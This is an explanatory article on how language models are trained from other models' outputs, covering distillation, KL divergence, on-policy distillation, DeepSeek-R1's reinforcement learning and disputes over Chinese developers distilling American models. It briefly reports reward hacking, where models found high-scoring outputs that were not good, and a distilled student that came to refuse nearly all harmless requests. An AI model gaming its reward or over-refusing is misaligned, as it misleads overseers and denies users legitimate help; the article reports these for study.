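# How AI systems learn from other AI systems: distillation, synthetic data, self-play and multi-agent training

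## Where a model's training signal comes from

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It gains its abilities through training, in which a developer gives it examples to imitate or scores its attempts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) so that its output comes closer to the examples or scores higher. These examples and scores are the training signal. People once supplied nearly all of it, but other AI models now supply a large share by writing answers for a new model to imitate, grading its work, setting it practice problems and playing against it.

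The teacher is the model whose outputs or judgements a developer uses for training, and the student is the model being trained. Synthetic data is training material that comes from a model or program rather than from people or the world. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models with feedback, Lambert dates the turning point for synthetic data to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, because weaker models were too unreliable to write or supervise training data. Synthetic data appeals to developers partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

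### Predicting text and earning reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, and rare words are usually several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training by next-token prediction uses existing text and, at each position, raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position.

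Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists the usual sources as web pages archived by the nonprofit Common Crawl, open code repositories and digitised books. The resulting base model continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and can still use next-token prediction.

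In reinforcement learning, the model has no text to copy. It makes attempts, something assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored higher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes one such method. The model produced 16 attempts at each question. On mathematics problems, an attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, with a further reward for correct formatting. The algorithm then calculated a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and formatting is ignored, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and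 the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek used this method to raise the accuracy of a model called R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says this needed a strong base model because training can move the correct answer to the top if it is already among the 15 or so most likely guesses. The case of 16 wrong attempts fits his account, since a model can't get the reward if it never produces the correct answer.

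A verifier is anything that checks whether an answer is right, such as a program that compares numbers, a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model. DeepSeek used rules to check mathematics and a compiler with test cases to check code. It excluded mathematical proofs from the training problems because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided using neural networks to score answers to reasoning problems because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good.

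### Whose attempts the student trains on

Suppose one person learns to drive by watching many hours of film of an instructor who never leaves the lane. When he first drifts towards the verge, he has seen nothing that shows him what to do. Another person drives from the start with the instructor beside her, who corrects her when she drifts.

A model's policy is its rule for choosing its next token or action. In on-policy training, the student learns from its own attempts, as in the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used. Pretraining and fine-tuning on somebody else's answers are off-policy, because something other than the student produced the sequences it learns from.

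Lambert uses a result from robotics to show why it matters whether a student trains on situations its teacher reaches or on those it reaches itself. If the student departs from its teacher at a rate of at most ε per step in situations the teacher reaches, its total error over a task of L steps can grow in proportion to εL², because each mistake leads to situations the training never covered. If the teacher corrects the student in the situations the student reaches, the growth falls to εL, so doubling the length of the task doubles the bound on error instead of quadrupling it. Lambert treats this more as an analogy than a theorem for language models, because their errors are differences between probabilities rather than clearly wrong actions. Recorded demonstrations from the teacher also have an advantage, since they can show the student actions it would never have tried.

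### KL divergence

Much of what follows depends on how far a student's probabilities lie from its teacher's. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens x,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between P and Q is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of each token's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, and a small example shows how much the order matters.

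Suppose the text so far is "She sat down on the", and the teacher gives 49.5% to "sofa", 49.5% to "couch" and 1% to "soup". One student spreads its probability broadly, giving these words 35%, 35% and 30%. Another gives 98% to "sofa" and 1% to each of the other words. In the forward direction, where the teacher is P, the divergence is 0.31 for the broad student and 1.59 for the narrow one, which has almost lost "couch". In the reverse direction, where the student is P, the divergence is 0.78 for the broad student and 0.63 for the narrow one, because the broad student's frequent "soup" now counts for more than the narrow student's missing "couch". Forward KL is therefore called mass-covering, since it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, and reverse KL is called mode-seeking, since it lets the student concentrate on one of the teacher's most likely outputs.

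The choice of direction follows from whose text the student trains on. Lambert derives the link in a few lines. The average next-token error of a student S on text from a teacher T is the cross-entropy H(T,S), and

$$H(T,S)=H(T)+D_{KL}(T\,\|\,S)$$

H(T) is the teacher's entropy, or unpredictability, which training the student cannot change. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text therefore minimises forward KL, whether or not the developer intended it. The same is true of pretraining, where the writers of the web are the teacher. When the samples come from the student, the natural quantity is reverse KL. Reinforcement learning also uses reverse KL to limit how far a model moves from an older copy of itself. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* includes a small penalty on this divergence, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the older copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

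### What counts as a capability

Measuring what a student model gains from a teacher requires a testable definition of capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers credit models with capabilities on loose grounds, and suggests statements of the form "model f matches function g over the set of inputs A". For example, "it can add" becomes "it gives the correct sum for pairs of three-digit numbers". Similarly, a capability here means a kind of task that a model performs at a measurable success rate on cases it was not trained on. An easy check for lucky or memorised answers is to alter the question. The answer should change when one of the numbers changes, but not when the question is merely reworded.

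A model can learn another model's style without matching its abilities, and human judges can miss the difference. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's conversations. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, these models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse. They had learned little beyond ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Training on a narrower task worked better, as 6,000 synthetic questions and answers of one factual type brought a student close to ChatGPT on that type. The finding is specific to its time and scale. The imitation datasets held at most 150 million tokens, whereas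 Lambert lists a 2025 reasoning dataset, OpenThoughts 3, at about 10 billion, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that small models trained on its outputs reason better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Ratings alone are still not a reliable measure, because an answer can sound right and be wrong.

Stored facts also need to be distinguished from capability. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compared a model that answers without looking anything up to a student taking a closed-book exam. But a model can memorise facts and still fail to answer questions about them. For *Physics of Language Models* (2023), researchers pretrained models on biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and asked about the other half. The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, but answered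 almost none of the new questions, even after 1,350 exposures to each person. Adding varied versions of each biography to the pretraining text improved the answers. Since the facts were the same in both conditions, a teacher model that only rephrases text may still improve a student model's test results.

### The sources of the signal

| Source | What the teacher supplies | Who decides what counts as right |
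|---|---|---|
| Human text | An example: the next token of a page that somebody wrote for other readers | Nobody judges; whatever the author wrote stands |
| Human demonstrations | An example: an answer that a person writes for the student to imitate | The person who writes it, under the developer's guidelines |
| Human ratings | A score, or a choice between two answers | The rater |
| A program that checks answers | A score, often just right or wrong | The program's rules, and so whoever wrote the tests or reference answers |
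| Another model's outputs | An example: an answer, or a probability for every possible next token | The teacher model, unless the developer filters its answers |
| Another model's judgements | A score, or a choice between two answers | The judging model, under criteria or training that people gave it |
| The model's own earlier versions | An example, a problem or an opponent | A verifier or the rules of a game; failing those, the older version |
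| Other agents | A problem, an opponent or a partner | The outcome: who won, or whether the task succeeded |

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, similarly divides the sources of scores, separating human feedback from self-critique, judging models and fixed rules. The table also includes sources of examples, problems and opponents.

The signals in the right-hand column often come indirectly from people. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes feedback from AI judges as indirect human feedback, because the judges themselves learned from human-annotated data. A verifier that looks purely mechanical may also be partly a model's work. Where programming contests did not publish their test cases, DeepSeek had one of its models write programs to generate new ones, then used known correct and incorrect submissions to remove the bad tests.

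A finished model's training signal can come from several sources. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek started with a base model trained on human text. It collected solutions from R1-Zero, the earlier version, and kept those with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model extended that style to more examples. Programs scored the mathematics and code. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model, a network that predicts preferences, on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order.

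For the row on other agents, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy. The other agent does not have to be an opponent. For example, *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a model that plays the human user so that assistants can practise with it. Its developers first trained it to predict the human's next message, using 21.2 million examples from 62 text collections, and then rewarded it for realistic behaviour. The assistant has to find its own solutions to the situations this simulated user presents.

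### Chatbot answers on the web, and a chess engine

Many web pages are no longer written by people. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) used an AI-writing detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls by Common Crawl between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest crawl, roughly 10% of all pages showed signs of AI authorship (The Next Web, 2026). Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over a third did. The rate was about 10% on .com addresses and about 1% on .edu and .gov. Detectors make mistakes, and developers filter what they take from the crawl, so these figures don't measure the share of AI text in any model's training set. But models are still exposed to it. GPT-5, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release.

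Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained its base model only on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company also told its paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Both statements can be true. A chatbot's answer on a forum still belongs in the table's row for another model's outputs, because the table classifies text by who produced it, not by what the developer meant to collect. The training step is ordinary next-token prediction whether or not the developer sought out such answers. When they are collected unintentionally, though, nobody has chosen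 the model that produced them, and the only filter is a stranger's decision to post them.

A chess engine is hard to classify for another reason. It searches through many possible continuations and returns a best move and an estimate of who stands better. In the middle of a game it cannot calculate to the end, so its evaluation is a very strong estimate rather than a verified answer. Training a student to reproduce the engine's moves or evaluations is learning from another model's outputs, even if the engine contains no neural network. If the engine grades moves that the student chose, it supplies judgements. With seven pieces or fewer on the board, the engine can be a true verifier, because chess programmers have worked out those endings exactly and stored the results for it to look up. The same engine can therefore belong in different rows of the table, depending on how many pieces remain.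 A developer can also train only on who won, as DeepMind did for the game of Go with AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself.

A student that copies the engine's estimates also copies its errors, while one that trains only on results has to discover good moves for itself. What can a student gain from each artificial source: a teacher's answers, the grades it gives, the problems it sets, or an opponent that is a copy of the student?

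## Distillation: learning from another model's outputs

Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted a single model that was small enough to serve many users but kept the accuracy of a large, slow model, or of several models whose predictions they averaged. Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed a group of models into one. Hinton and colleagues used a photograph of a BMW to illustrate what such a student can learn. A good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The label "BMW" doesn't include that difference, so a student trained only on labels has to learn it from other pictures.

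### Soft targets and temperature

A classifier first computes a raw score, the logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class i and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities without changing their order.

Suppose a teacher model gives a handwritten 2 logits of 6 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7", ignoring the other digits. The probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 at temperature 1, and 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 at temperature 4. If a student matches the first two logits but gives "7" a logit of 2, its probability for "7" is too high by only 0.014 at temperature 1, but by 0.064 at temperature 4. The probabilities at temperature 4 therefore show the student more clearly how much less this 2 resembles a 7 than a 3. For a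 2 in someone else's handwriting, the teacher might give "7" a higher logit than "3".

Hinton and colleagues trained the student on these softened probabilities, or soft targets, and computed the student's own probabilities at the same high temperature. After training, the student ran at temperature 1. Where they also had the correct labels, they combined two errors:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H(p_T,q_T)+\lambda\,H(y,q_1)$$

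H is the cross-entropy, $p_T$ and $q_T$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, $q_1$ is the student's at temperature 1, and y is the label. λ is the label's weight, and small values generally worked best. Raising the temperature shrinks the gap between $p_T$ and $q_T$ by a factor of roughly T, and shrinks the effect of each logit on them by another factor of T. Multiplying by T² corrects for this, so the soft targets don't count for less as the temperature rises.

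The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. The large network had been trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and the soft targets passed on some of the benefit to the smaller network, which had not.

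Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that a 3 almost never occurs. After they raised its bias towards answering "3", it misread only 14. They chose the size of that increase using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Still, the student had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

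The method also worked on a speech recognition system close to the one behind Android's voice search. A single model classified 58.9% of short sound frames correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten models raised this to 61.1%. A single distilled model of the original size reached 60.8%.

### Three methods under one name

A developer can distil a language model the way Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier, treating each token in the vocabulary as a class. The developer runs the teacher on some text, records its probabilities at each position and trains the student to match them. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens.

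A cruder method, called sequence-level distillation, is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers by ordinary next-token prediction. It needs only text, so anyone who can query a model can try it, with or without the owner's permission. Gudibande and colleagues made their imitations of ChatGPT this way in 2023, and DeepSeek later used the same basic method to train small reasoning models on R1's outputs.

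Sampled answers are an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, as Lu explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), so training on either has the same objective. But each example shows more when it includes the probabilities. If the earlier teacher's probabilities are recorded, one example shows that it split them almost evenly between "sofa" and "couch", whereas a sampled sentence contains only one of the two words.

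On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student learns in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, compared all three methods, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the teacher, two smaller base models as students and 57,000 hard mathematics problems. These are the students' average scores, in per cent, on a school competition (AMC 2023) and a broader set of problems (MATH-500):

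| Training | 1.7B student, AMC 2023 | 1.7B student, MATH-500 | 4B student, AMC 2023 | 4B student, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.0 | 56.4 | 39.1 | 57.7 |
| Matching probabilities | 30.9 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 47.4 |
| Sampled answers | 32.2 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 55.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 66.6 | 56.6 | 79.1 |

The first two methods left the 4-billion-parameter student worse than before on both tests. Shao and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but training on sampled answers can work. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 sampled answers, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024, the competition DeepSeek used to test R1-Zero. The lab later improved that model further with on-policy distillation.

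### Scoring the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student first writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass, writing nothing itself, and returns the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. If $c_t$ is everything before token $y_t$, the signal for that token is

$$A_t=\log \pi_{teacher}(y_t\mid c_t)-\log \pi_{student}(y_t\mid c_t)$$

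Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. For example, if the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the signal is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9. The average signal over tokens drawn from the student is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so increasing it moves the student closer to the teacher. After each update, the student generates new answers and the process repeats.

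A teacher's scores can distinguish one token from another, whereas DeepSeek's reinforcement learning gave every token in a right answer the same weight, including those in a pointless detour. Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The tokens that began the misguided steps received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. The signal can only be as good as the teacher, because it measures how likely the teacher would be to produce each token and includes no separate check of the answer.

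A developer also has to decide whether a token's score should include what happens after it. Thinking Machines Lab counted only the token itself. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, analysed the alternative, which also counts how closely the teacher and student agree on the rest of the answer. This pulls the student towards openings after which the two models already agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose them. In one experiment, the teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, but the student that learned from whole-answer scores refused nearly all of them. The students that learned from token-by-token scores didn't develop this excessive refusal.

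The subtraction in the formula only makes sense if both models chose from the same tokens, which normally restricts the method to models from one family. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid this restriction. The algorithm moves through the answer in both models' tokens until both have covered the same characters, and treats that stretch as a unit. It then divides the teacher's log probability for the stretch among the student's tokens, in proportion to the student's own log probabilities. If the student's two tokens have log probabilities of −1 and −3, and the teacher's total for the same characters is −2, the targets are −0.5 and −1.5. Subtracting the student's values gives signals of +0.5 and +1.5. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from sampled answers scored 34.2% on AIME 2025, and further teaching from R1 with this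 method raised its score to 42.5%.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Alibaba compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation when it built Qwen3. According to figures Thinking Machines Lab reprints from the Qwen3 technical report, a small model that had already learned from sampled answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). On-policy distillation from the same kind of starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The gap was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where distillation scored 63.3% and reinforcement learning scored 61.3%.

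Thinking Machines Lab then raised its own model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. It estimated that training on more sampled answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach the same score. The lower figure assumes that the teacher's answers already exist, while the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. Both figures are extrapolated, because the company did not train on the two million prompts it thought the alternative would need. It calculated the teacher's compute for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but actually used the 8-billion-parameter one, which had given slightly better results as a teacher.

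Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods more cleanly by running them in succession. It trained a base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing. The saving applies only to the second model, since the first still needed all 70 steps. The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a strategy, and a student can learn the final strategy without repeating the search.

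DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model directly by large-scale reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project. The reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the fine-tuned model scored 72.6%. The distilled 7-billion and 14-billion models, which also started from older Qwen models, scored 55.5% and 69.7%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model later reached 86% after learning from a newer version of R1.

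For a small model, the evidence favours learning from a good teacher over starting reinforcement learning from scratch. But the teacher must first acquire its own ability, and distillation alone does not train the student to surpass it. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) therefore distils first and uses reinforcement learning afterwards, arguing that the teachers limit what the student can learn from the distillation error, while a reward does not depend on them.

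### Several teachers for one student

By 2026 developers were also using distillation to combine models of the same size. Reinforcement learning on mathematics needs different rewards and software from reinforcement learning on programming, and training on everything at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a base model on a broad set of examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train three separate specialists from that model, in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Finally, they had the original fine-tuned model write answers in all three fields and the matching specialist score each one.

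The results are scaled so that 0 is the student before this last stage and 1 is the specialist in each field. Distillation from the three specialists scored 0.937 on average. Reinforcement learning on all the fields together scored 0.882, fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers 0.824, and training on the fields one after another 0.775. Two ways of combining the specialists' parameters directly scored 0.857 and 0.328. Multi-teacher distillation had the highest average because it lost little in any field, although joint reinforcement learning beat it on AIME 2025, 52.7% to 51.5%. Distillation also let separate teams train their specialists in parallel, so a failed run in one field did not delay the others.

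Xiaomi, a Chinese company where several of the researchers work, used the same procedure to train MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student scored slightly higher than the specialist on five of seven benchmarks. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists other large models that use multi-teacher distillation, including GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists.

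It is still unclear whether the on-policy part is necessary, even though so many developers have adopted the method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites other researchers who found that well-tuned training on the teachers' own answers worked just as well, and that merging parameters recovered most of the gains. In its own experiments with models that handle images as well as text, a merge closed 67% of the gap between the base model and its teachers before any distillation. The weak result of 0.328 that Ma and colleagues got from plain averaging may therefore be due more to the recipe than to merging in general.

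### When a better teacher does not help

Ma and colleagues also replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%, compared with 65.3% after distillation from the original specialist. When they trained on the larger teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student had written, the score fell to below 1%. At the start of training, the larger teacher's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the original specialist's were, measured by KL divergence. The larger teacher assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote, so the student received mainly penalties and few examples of what to do instead.

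Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, studied such failures in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They argue that a teacher needs to reason similarly to the student and offer something the student hasn't already learned. In one comparison, the student was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1. It didn't improve when the teacher was the 7-billion version, which had been trained on the same data. Another 1.5-billion model, JustRL, had received further reinforcement learning and scored slightly lower than the 7-billion version. With JustRL as the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between its own score and JustRL's.

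They then swapped the roles, so that JustRL was the student and the model it had just taught, its own earlier version from before reinforcement learning, was the teacher. JustRL lost everything that reinforcement learning had added and fell back almost exactly to its old score. This is unsurprising, since distillation brings a student closer to its teacher whether the teacher is better or worse. But when they used the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, JustRL fell to about the same level along nearly the same path, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL. A teacher's test results were therefore almost no help in predicting which way its scores on individual tokens would push the student.

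To see what changed during training, Li and colleagues compared the student's list of most likely next tokens with the teacher's at every position in the student's answers. In a successful run, the two lists shared about 72% of their tokens at first and over 91% later. In the failed run, the overlap did not change. The shared tokens already carried 97% to 99% of each model's probability, and training on them alone worked nearly as well as training on the student's whole list. In these experiments, on-policy distillation mostly changed the probabilities the student assigned to tokens that were already plausible under both models.

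The failing 7-billion-parameter teacher still gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher average score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. Li and colleagues suspect that its scores on different tokens pushed the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they did not test this. Their requirement that the teacher have new knowledge also needs an independent measure, because at present the clearest sign that a teacher's extra ability can be transferred is that distillation succeeds. The 7-billion-parameter model solved problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter one could not, yet distillation from it failed.

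Li and colleagues found that they could remedy mismatched styles of reasoning by fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's written answers before starting on-policy distillation. This student did better throughout than one that skipped the fine-tuning. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses token overlap to compare starting points and select teachers. Very long answers remain a problem. When Li and colleagues let the teacher take over from the student after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. By then the teacher was continuing text it would not have written, and its scores had also become less useful.

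Reverse KL can also be slow to correct a student that is far from its teacher. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives probability 0.0001 to the one the teacher gives 0.9. With forward KL, the gradient that raises the student's logit for that token is about 0.9. With reverse KL, it is only about 0.001, because it is multiplied by the student's probability. Strauss and colleagues proved that this can leave a student stuck far from its teacher. They confirmed it with a programming task that required tools released after the student model. The student learned to use the tools with forward KL and struggled with reverse KL, although reverse KL did as well or better when the student already had some competence.

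Reverse KL also makes the student's output less varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that probability was spread widely over several tokens at 18.5% of positions in the teacher's output and 6.8% in the student's. Adding forward KL where the teacher's probability was widely spread made a 4-billion-parameter student 5 percentage points more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts.

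A stronger teacher can also be the wrong choice when the student learns only from written answers. Guha and colleagues (2025), who built the OpenThoughts datasets, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on some of the reasoning tests they were targeting. Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect in pretraining, with students trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Past a certain point, making the teacher better made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it. They found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a computing budget that grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining is usually the better use of computing.

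### A model as its own teacher

A teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student. Furlanello and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same design as their teachers and found that these "born-again networks" often did better than the originals. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) reports that other researchers have found the same with students of equal capacity. Some of the benefit may have little to do with what the teacher has learned. Label smoothing, an old technique that discourages overconfidence by moving a little probability from the correct label to all the others, can also help, and it is mathematically the same as learning from a teacher that gives every answer the same probability.

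An earlier version of a language model can restore abilities that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher in on-policy distillation. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and knowledge of the documents rose further, to 41%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers would not have been a safe substitute, since it made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions when the lab tried it. This is probably because each batch of samples differs a little from the model's true probabilities. Training on one batch would therefore change the model, and the remaining answers would no longer quite match what it would produce.

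Self-distillation can also change a model's habits. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), the developers of the Miles training software report that a Qwen3.5 model learned shorter reasoning from a teacher and maintained its performance, with no reward for solving the task.

In a harder case to classify, a developer gives one copy of a model a mathematics problem together with its solution, and another copy the problem alone. The second copy writes an answer and the first scores each token. Li and colleagues cite several projects from 2026 that use a teacher with this kind of privileged information. Both copies have the same parameters, so the teacher has no skill that the student lacks. What it has is the solution, s. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, Bayes' rule would give its signal a simple meaning:

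$$\log\frac{P(y_t\mid c_t,s)}{P(y_t\mid c_t)}=\log\frac{P(s\mid c_t,y_t)}{P(s\mid c_t)}$$

The left side is the teacher's log probability for a token minus the student's. The right side is how much the token raises the model's own estimate that the text will reach the solution. This difference gives a signal for each token, even though the solution doesn't score tokens individually. For example, if the student gives a probability of 0.2 to a token that begins a useful substitution, and the teacher, which is the copy that has seen the solution, gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10.

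Whoever supplied the solution therefore determines what counts as right, and the model estimates which steps lead there. This is closer to learning from a worked example than to learning from a better model. If the model can't follow the solution when it is given one, the copy that doesn't see the solution can learn little from it.

Real models are not perfectly consistent, and a copy that is given the answer may write differently. It has less need to test a doubtful step or try a second approach, and it could give low scores to the tokens that a student without the answer needs. A blogger, nrehiew, raises a related worry in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that some of the largest differences between the two copies may be stylistic. A verifier's reward gives less information about each token but is a less biased measure of the result. The teacher's scores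 can't establish whether the student has gained a capability, which depends on how often it solves new problems without seeing a solution.

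## How much a developer gains from a competitor's model

American developers and officials say that several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), have trained their models on the outputs of American ones on an enormous scale. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, 17 November 2026). Much of the dispute is therefore about contracts and trade, but it also raises the question of how much weaker the Chinese models would be if their developers had never used a competitor's outputs.

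### What the accusers counted

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples.

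Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges (a request to Claude and its reply). In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covered three companies. Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators on 10 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures.

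| Published in 2026 | Company | Period | Exchanges (more than) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
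| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. The June figure for Alibaba shouldn't be added to them, because the periods overlap.

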